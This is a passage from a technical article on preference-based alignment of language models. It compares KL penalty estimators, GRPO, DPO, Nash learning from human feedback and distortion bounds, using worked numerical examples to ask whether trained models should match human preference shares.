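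In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used five fresh responses per problem. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

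K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss was unstable in some Qwen runs and most Llama runs, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like training with no penalty, as expected from the zero average gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, but K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains for Qwen were 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on the science questions. For Llama, they were 15.94% and 3.65%.

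Shah and colleagues also tested putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for K1 and K3. Both versions outperformed K3 in the loss alone. This supports their explanation that the difference comes from the gradient rather than some other property of K1.

They also trained models on responses from older versions of the policy, as large systems often do to save time. None of the four configurations then has an unbiased gradient, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised training that failed without a penalty.

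Accuracy fell as β rose, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best with no KL penalty. These experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show which configuration comes closer to people's preference shares.

### Where GRPO settles

GRPO changes the reward as well as the penalty. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) look for a stationary policy, one that a further round of training would leave unchanged. They ignore the clipping that limits individual updates.

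Let S(y) be the average normalised score of response y when the rest of its group comes from the current policy. GRPO puts K3 in the loss, so its penalty acts as forward KL. Setting the slope to zero, and using the fact that scores in each group add up to zero, gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − S(y)/β)

for every response that keeps some probability. The KL optimum instead multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales. GRPO's formula is also a fixed-point equation, because S(y) depends on the policy on the left-hand side.

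In a group of two, GRPO always scores the better response 1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their rewards. If p is A's share, A is paired with B with probability 1 − p, so S(A) = 1 − p. With β = 1, the equation becomes p² = π_ref(A), and a neutral reference model gives A a 70.7% share. This is close to 70% only by coincidence, since GRPO gives the same 70.7% whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A.

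Larger groups don't restore the lost information. As the group grows, each response's score approaches its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. With two possible responses, that standard deviation is proportional to the reward gap, so the gap cancels. The standard deviation also shrinks as the policy concentrates on A, which magnifies the scores relative to the penalty.

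The next table gives A's share at β = 1 for the original algorithm and for the changes that Vojnovic and Yun consider.

| Algorithm | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 94.9% | 70.7% | 31.6% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 99.2% | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Reverse KL restored, groups of two | 96.1% | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| No division by the standard deviation, very large groups | 94.4% | 68.3% | 26.5% |
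| Both changes, very large groups | 95.5% | 70.0% | 20.6% |

Restoring reverse KL brings back the exponential form, π ∝ π_ref · exp(S/β), but the policy still does not depend on the size of the majority. With large groups, the solution may not be unique. For a neutral reference model and β = 2, probabilities of 76.5% and 98.6% for the majority's answer both satisfy the equation. Training from an even split reaches the lower value, while a policy that starts above the higher value moves to 100%.

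Without the division, the size of the reward gap matters again. The average score is then the centred reward times 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, so small groups slightly strengthen the effective penalty. Making both changes turns the algorithm back into KL-regularised RLHF, so it again depends on the reference model.

A noisy reward gives GRPO some information about the size of a majority. Suppose a new annotator judges each pair, and A wins 70% of the time. Vojnovic and Yun show that the result for groups of two then depends on β divided by the winning margin, which is 0.4 here. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, matching a share q requires β = 2q(1 − q). This is 0.42 for a 70–30 split and 0.18 for a 90–10 split, so no single β matches both.

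Vojnovic and Yun cite a default β of 0.04 in a widely used training library. At that value, A's share is at least 96% for groups of two and 99.8% for very large groups, as long as the reference model ever produces A and the reward model scores it higher.

### Runs that stop before the optimum

Some optima are too extreme for any run to reach. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of β = 0.001 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL optimum then multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by e^1000, or about 10^434. They add that, because of normalised rewards and clipping, real updates need not be directed towards this optimum.

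Progress also slows as the policy concentrates on one response. In the running example, the slope of expected reward with respect to A's log-odds is 0.847 · p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches one. Starting from an even split, plain gradient ascent with a step size of one and no penalty raises p above 70% within 5 steps, but takes about 16 steps in total to reach 90%, 130 to reach 99% and 1,200 to reach 99.9%. A run with a small β can therefore stop well short of its optimum and keep more minority responses than the formula predicts. How many more depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

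Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the ratio of reward gap to β set to 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Higher ratios made accuracy level off sooner, and the lowest ratio ended with the lowest accuracy. Changing the ratio also changed the size of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more extreme optimum.

Another experiment used a small entropy bonus for the first 500 steps and then removed it. Entropy rose at first, but the run returned to the path of ordinary training and reached no higher accuracy. This suggests that a designer who wants to match preferences cannot use a temporary entropy bonus in place of an objective with the right optimum.

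### What DPO inherits from the KL optimum

DPO skips the reward model and the sampling, but it starts from the same KL optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses. DPO can therefore replace the reward gap with β times the change in the policy's log-odds relative to the reference model, and fit that directly to human choices. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, the log-odds of A must rise by 0.847/β. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives A 90%, the odds rise from 9:1 to 21:1, and A's share is again 95.5%.

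*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that every method derived from the RLHF objective, including IPO, stays anchored to the reference model by design. The paper treats a policy that prefers the less popular response as a sign that β or the reward model needs adjusting. But adjusting β doesn't make the policy's response shares match the target distribution.

With limited data, DPO can also miss the KL optimum. If three annotators compare A with B, there is a 34% chance that all three choose A. DPO's loss for that pair then keeps falling as A's odds grow, whatever the value of β, and nothing in that pair's data stops B's probability from approaching zero. A reward model fitted to the same votes has a similar problem, but early stopping or a cap keeps the reward gap between A and B finite, and the KL penalty then leaves B some probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja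 and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at its solution, not during training, which makes it more prone to overfitting.

DPO's loss also constrains only the odds between responses that annotators compared. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, a policy that gives A 7%, B 3% and untested responses 90% fits the pair as well as one that gives A 70% and B 30%. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem showing that methods such as DPO need data covering everything the policy might generate, while reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the optimal policy generates. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own responses, and this can reveal that an untested response is bad.

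### When the model cannot represent the optimum

Even with unlimited data, training may miss the target distribution if the model is too inflexible to represent it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the closest fit the model allows, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If no exact fit exists, the result depends on which pairs are compared.

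Their example has three responses, here called D, E and F, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot raise both D and E relative to F. If nearly all the comparisons are between D and F, DPO raises the probability of D, which lowers the probability of E, the best response. The table shows the result for a uniform reference model and β = 10, in the extreme case where DPO is trained only on comparisons of D with F.

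| Policy | D | E | F | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| KL optimum for an unrestricted model | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 1.07 |
| KL-regularised RLHF within the restricted model | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 1.02 |
| DPO within the restricted model | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.97 |

DPO ends up with a lower average reward than the reference model, even though the comparisons contain no errors. A real language model has billions of parameters, so the example proves that this failure is possible but not that it is common.

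The preference-matching objective can also miss its target when the model is restricted. The target for these rewards is 24.5% for D, 66.5% for E and 9.0% for F. Within the restricted model, maximising expected reward plus entropy gives 9.1% for D, 66.4% for E and 24.5% for F, while supervised training on samples from the target gives 14.6%, 56.6% and 28.8%. Zhang (2026) likewise notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that algorithms sharing the KL optimum can settle on different policies when the model is restricted.

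### Tools that respond at random

When a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, even a perfectly flexible policy may not be able to reach the KL formula's distribution. Each trajectory includes the tools' outputs as well as the model's own text. Applied to whole trajectories, the formula makes high-reward ones more likely, including those whose reward came from lucky tool outputs that the policy doesn't control.

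Zhang gives a minimal counterexample. The model has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, so every policy succeeds half the time. With β = 1, the formula's target success rate is 73.1%, which no policy can achieve.

The mistake affects behaviour when the model can choose between actions. Suppose one action always earns 0.5, another is a gamble that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reference model chooses each half the time. Both have the same expected reward, so the best attainable policy under the KL objective still chooses each half the time. But an algorithm that imitates past trajectories, weighting each by exp(r/β), favours the gamble because its successes get much larger weights. With β = 0.1, the resulting policy gambles 98.7% of the time.

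The problem doesn't arise for ordinary text generation, or for tools that always return the same output for the same history. For random tools, Zhang sets a target for each decision, using the average reward that follows it. A policy can reach these targets, but the distribution they jointly define over whole responses generally differs from the KL optimum. A designer who wants to match preferences would likewise have to define the target over the model's decisions, because the model cannot make a random tool reproduce the outcomes people prefer.

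## Whether preference shares are the right target

Xiao and colleagues call the reference model's influence on the KL optimum a bias, but that influence can also be seen as the purpose of the method. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what the trained model should do.

### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior distribution over responses, the factor exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and the KL optimum as the posterior. In the running example, with β = 1 and the reference model that gives A 90% of the time, the prior odds for A are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the evidence ratio of 7 to 3 gives posterior odds of 21 to 1. On this reading, KL-regularised RLHF hits its target exactly, because the target is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo*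 (2026) restates and proves the equivalence.

Korbak and colleagues split alignment into choosing a distribution that describes the desired behaviour and then finding a way to approximate it. Xiao and colleagues object to the choice of distribution, which the Bayesian framework leaves open. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The natural target sets the probability of every reply that swears to zero and rescales the reference model's probabilities for the rest. The designer wants everything else about the model to stay the same, so preserving the reference model's proportions among clean replies is part of the goal.

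The Bayesian argument is weaker for opinions. Multiplying odds is correct when two independent pieces of evidence bear on one unknown fact. If a doctor considers one diagnosis nine times as likely as another, and a test result is 7/3 times as likely under the first, the odds should become 21 to 1. But the share of people who prefer A is a quantity to estimate, and a Bayesian would let survey data override the initial guess. Suppose the guess is 90% and carries as much weight as ten survey answers. If 7 out of 10 people then choose A, the estimate falls to 80%. If 700 out of 1,000 do, it falls to 70.2%.

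Under KL-regularised RLHF, the data never override the reference model in this way. More comparisons make the estimated reward gap more precise, but the gap stays at 0.847 and the optimum at 95.5%. Lowering β gives the evidence more weight, but setting β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, which moves the optimum to 99.998%. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

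### What users get from a matched model

Xiao and colleagues want models to match preference shares only on questions of opinion or taste. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that giving only one response can suppress minority preferences, particularly when a prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact.

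Even on matters of taste, matching preference shares satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose seven people in ten always prefer A and the other three always prefer B. A model that always answers A gives 70% of users the answer they prefer. A model that answers A 70% of the time, whoever is asking, gives only 58% of users the answer they prefer (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The minority now gets its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never, but the majority loses more in total. The case for matching therefore has to rest on representation or variety.

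Variety matters most when people use a model repeatedly. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that sampling from a mixture of policies preserves the population's diversity over many uses, which can be especially valuable in creative work. They also list other ways to handle disagreement, such as showing several answers side by side, writing a consensus statement or choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preference.

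None of those alternatives requires the model's output probabilities to equal preference shares. For example, if the restaurant chain asks a matched model once to choose between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, it gets the name of one dish and learns almost nothing about how its customers' preferences split. It would need about 320 answers to estimate the split to within five percentage points. A model that always replied "about 70% of your customers would prefer the meat dish" would give the chain the same information in one answer.

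### Seventy per cent of what?

The 58% figure is based on the assumption that people have fixed tastes. If everyone is nearly indifferent instead, giving some users B does very little harm, but there is also no minority to represent.

One comparison per person is not enough to distinguish these cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, two per person are enough to identify the distribution of tastes, under some conditions on their structure. For a simple example, suppose we ask everyone the same question twice. If tastes are fixed, everyone gives the same answer both times. If each person chooses afresh with a 70% chance of A, only 58% do. A real survey would have to ask a related question the second time, because people remember what they said. Response times and best-of-three questions can also reveal how strongly people feel.

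Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent deployments often replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training the reward model. A 70–30 split then becomes 100–0 in the data, and no regulariser can recover the original split. The shares also depend on who did the annotating. Korbak and colleagues observe that most RLHF studies up to 2022 recruited crowdworkers from either the United States alone or the United States and Southeast Asia.

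When people rank three or more responses differently, the fitted rewards may not reproduce the share of people who favour each response. Liu and colleagues give an example with five annotators and three responses, here called X, Y and Z. Two annotators rank them X, Y, Z, and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. The table compares their first choices with the preference-matching policy for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards, assuming that annotators compare every pair equally often.

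| Response | First choice of | Comparisons won | Share under the preference-matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 70% | 51% |
| Y | 0% | 20% | 11% |
| Z | 60% | 60% | 38% |

Z is the first choice of a majority, but X gets the largest share. Y gets 11% even though all five annotators prefer X to it. This follows from a theorem that Halpern and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate against the other candidates. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so the rewards rank responses by how often they win overall. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, which favours broadly acceptable responses over those with both strong support and strong opposition.

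### One opinion in ten wordings

The target also depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose opinion A has one wording and opinion B has ten, which people like equally. Between A and any one wording of B, people split 70 to 30. The preference-matching weights are 7/3 for A and 1 for each wording of B, so A's share is

(7/3) / (7/3 + 10) ≈ 18.9%.

The ten wordings of B, the less popular opinion, together make up 81.1% of answers. A better reward model would not help, because the odds between any two strings are already correct.

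Adding a second wording of B reduces A's share because the Plackett–Luce model's independence assumption requires the new wording to take the same proportion of support from A as from the first wording. People would probably choose an opinion first and then a wording, as in the nested logit model, but the entropy bonus does not match that model.

The KL penalty handles multiple wordings of an opinion better than preference matching does. If the reference model's 10% for opinion B is split among ten wordings, the total is still 10%, so the KL optimum still gives A odds of 21 to 1. The preference-matching policy is also a Bayesian posterior, but its prior gives every string the same probability. Preference matching therefore replaces a prior that reflects how often opinions appear in text with one that reflects how many ways they can be worded.

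A designer who wants a 70–30 split between opinions needs a prior that treats the opinions equally. The designer can build one by dividing each wording's reference probability by the reference model's total probability for the opinion it expresses, then giving every opinion the same weight. With β = 1, the KL optimum gives A 70%, and the wordings of B keep their reference proportions, which helps with fluency. But this requires sorting every possible response by opinion, and people may disagree about when two answers express the same one.

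Adding near-copies of a response can also substantially change what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns, according to a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that Halpern and colleagues describe. In the example with five annotators, suppose we add three more wordings of X, and annotators split evenly between the wordings. Each wording of X now wins 58% of its comparisons while Z still wins 60%, so Z overtakes X. This cannot happen if the Bradley–Terry model describes the population exactly, because the true rewards then fit any set of candidates.

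Procaccia and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response's weight is the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Their guarantee requires preferences to change gradually between similar responses, and it depends on how the designer measures similarity. It also covers only the rewards, so ten wordings of one answer still get ten shares under the preference-matching policy, even when their rewards are correct.

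### Preference cycles

Some patterns of preference do not fit any reward function. Liu and colleagues use a classic example in which a third of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. To fit it, a reward function would have to score X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, which is impossible.

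Liu and colleagues prove that rewards can match the majority's choice in every pair of responses if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They assume that each person has a strict ranking and that no pair ties exactly. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, and any rewards that decrease down that order will work. This is a weaker requirement than preference matching, because the rewards need only predict which response wins each pair, not the proportion of people who prefer it.

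They also prove that cycles are almost certain when a fixed panel of at least three annotators ranks enough responses. They assume that each annotator draws a ranking by the same sequential rule as the Plackett–Luce model, with weights that stay between two positive limits. The probability of at least one cycle among n responses is then at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

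If three annotators each rank three responses at random, the majority preference forms a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the probability that none has a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%.

However, these cycles come from the small panel, not the population. If everyone draws rankings by this rule, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A reward function can represent those shares, and a very large panel would show no cycles as long as all the weights differ. The theorem therefore shows that no reward can reproduce every majority vote of a small panel, but a designer interested in the wider population would not want it to. Whether populations themselves have cyclic preferences is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues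 cite a real case, but their theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

The preference-matching policy can still be reasonable when preferences form a cycle. In the example with three equal groups, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the policy gives each response a probability of one third. This matches the share of people who rank that response first, although the rewards wrongly predict an even split in every pair.

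### Learning the distribution directly

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) aims at preference shares without training a reward model. (It is a different method from Soft Preference Learning, which separates the weights on entropy and the reference model.) It treats the policy itself as a prediction about people. If the policy produces one of two responses, the probability that it produces the first is

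π(y_1|x) / [π(y_1|x) + π(y_2|x)].

Training fits this probability to human choices. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−(1/α) · log( π(y_w|x)^α / [π(y_w|x)^α + π(y_l|x)^α] )

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Apart from the factor 1/α, this is the loss for Soft Preference Learning with no reference term and an entropy weight of α.

The paper proves that the only minimiser is proportional to exp(r/α) if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data cover every pair of responses and the policy can be any distribution. At the minimum, the policy's odds raised to the power α equal the odds in people's choices. With α = 1, the minimiser is the preference-matching policy, which the paper interprets as the distribution of a hypothetical expert whose choices generated the data. In the running example, this policy gives A 70% regardless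 of the reference model.

DPO lets the policy drift towards untested responses. To discourage this, the complete method adds a KL penalty estimated on the policy's own samples, but the penalty also moves the optimum. With α = 1 and the reference model that gives A 90% of the time, A's share at the optimum is 81.2% when the penalty has a weight of 1 and 72.5% when it has a weight of 0.1.

Both figures lie between the target and the reference model, whereas KL-regularised RLHF with β = 1 gives 95.5%. This is because the preference loss is lowest at 70%, so it pulls the policy back from 90%, while expected reward pushes it towards 100%.

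The method still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption without a reward model, though, because log π now serves as the reward. It still predicts an even split for every pair in the three-way cycle, and it still gives ten wordings of the same opinion ten separate shares.

### Games between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, can represent cycles because it never reduces preferences to a single score. A preference model estimates the probability that people prefer one policy's response to another's. The training objective is to find the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each response one third of the time.

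In the running example, NLHF always answers A, and it would do so even if only 51% preferred A. Liu and colleagues prove that NLHF gives more than one response only if no response beats every other by majority vote. They also show that an overall winner becomes rare as a fixed panel ranks more responses. With three annotators, the probability that n responses include an overall winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The variety in NLHF therefore comes from cycles in the majority vote, and the size of a minority has no effect when there is an overall winner.

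Even when majority preferences form a cycle, NLHF's shares need not match the shares of people who like each response best. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses X, Y, Z, 20% rank them Y, Z, X and 40% rank them Z, X, Y. First choices therefore split 40/20/40 between X, Y and Z, but NLHF gives 20/20/60. Its policy has to make the opponent's three options equally good, and if it gave X a higher share, the opponent would exploit this by more often playing Z, which most people prefer to X.

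In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different payoff could make the game's solution match preferences. They let the payoff be any smooth function of the share of people who prefer one response to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this share depends only on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, so the payoff for response i against a different response j is f(p_i/p_j), where p_i is the target probability of i. When both policies give the same response, the payoff is a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on the number of responses n.

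Their theorem states that no such payoff makes the target the only solution for every possible target. If the target is the only solution, it must earn the same average payoff against every response j. Moving a little probability between two other responses must preserve this equality, which leads to the condition

f(x) + x·f′(x) = constant.

Its solutions are f(x) = a + c/x for constants a and c. The target's average payoff against response j is then

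a + [C + (n − 1)c − a] · p_j.

The expression in brackets must be zero to be the same for every j. It is zero for every n only if c = 0 and a = C. But then every payoff is the same, so every policy is a solution and the target is not unique.

The restriction on n is essential. Shi and colleagues note that a payoff of −p_j/p_i for different responses and n − 1 for identical ones makes matching possible. This payoff would work for a designer who lists five dishes and so knows n, but for open-ended text n is enormous and usually unknown.

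The theorem also covers only games without a regulariser, and Shi and colleagues leave regularised games for future work. At least one regularised game matches preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win are r_i − r_j, so if these are the payoff, the opponent's choices don't affect a player's best policy. If each player also receives an entropy bonus with a weight of one, they maximise expected reward plus entropy, and the solution is the preference-matching policy. So the impossibility result confirms the need for a regulariser but doesn't rule out game-based training.

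### Average satisfaction

A designer may care less about proportions than about how satisfied users are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it sees only comparisons. Each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses response i over response j with probability σ(b·[u(i) − u(j)]). The number b measures how sharply choices follow utilities. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the penalty strength.)

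A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves. It is calculated for the population that makes this ratio largest, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable when each user provides one comparison. For example, let b = 5, and suppose about 20% of users assign utility 1 to one special response and 0 to the others. The remaining 80% assign 0 to the special response and 0.1 to each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so the special response wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. No method can therefore identify the special response from this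 data, even though its average utility is 0.199 and each of the others averages 0.080.

With many responses, any method can therefore do little better than guess, and its distortion is about 2.5. Making the majority's utilities smaller brings the ratio close to the general lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove:

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

This equals 2.53 at b = 5 and is close to b/2 when b is large. The table gives their results for b = 5.

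| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
| NLHF | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | More than 2.53, at most 6.42 | No general bound of this kind; grows exponentially with b in some cases |

The proof for NLHF uses two straight lines that bound the logistic curve. The curve is steep for small differences in utility and flat for large ones, so a win rate above one half guarantees only a limited amount of utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Putting that win rate into the bounds shows that the highest average utility is at most 2.53 times the NLHF policy's.

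RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit because the comparisons may involve responses that the policy cannot give. Suppose nearly all comparisons include an excellent response that the reference model almost never produces. Most users find a second response slightly useful, and a tiny minority loves a third that is worthless to everyone else. Both lose to the excellent response almost every time, but the third loses slightly less often because the minority always chooses it. The reward model therefore ranks the third above the second. The KL limit rules out the excellent response, so the policy gives the third, which nearly everyone finds worthless. This example depends on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens without one.

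Preference matching can also do badly by this measure, even when all users agree. Suppose b = 5, one response has a utility of 1 for everyone, and 1,000 others have a utility of 0. The good response wins 99.3% of its comparisons and has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, in the preference-matching policy. But the bad responses have a combined weight of 1,000, so the policy gives the good one only 12.9% of the time. The distortion is 7.7, and it grows without limit as the number of bad responses increases. NLHF would always give the good response, as would RLHF without a KL limit.

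Average utility is not the only reasonable measure of success. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response has the higher product of users' utilities, a standard measure that gives more weight to the worst off. One comparison per person is not enough information to make that choice.

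Knowing something about each user can avoid part of the conflict between majority and minority. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user with opposite tastes. Any single distribution of responses gives an average utility of one half, but a policy that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite, for an average of 1. Their algorithm extends the NLHF guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, still using one comparison per user. The worst-case bound does not improve if group membership is unrelated to tastes, but a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to give.

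Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, so a designer might still want some users to receive answers they would not have chosen.
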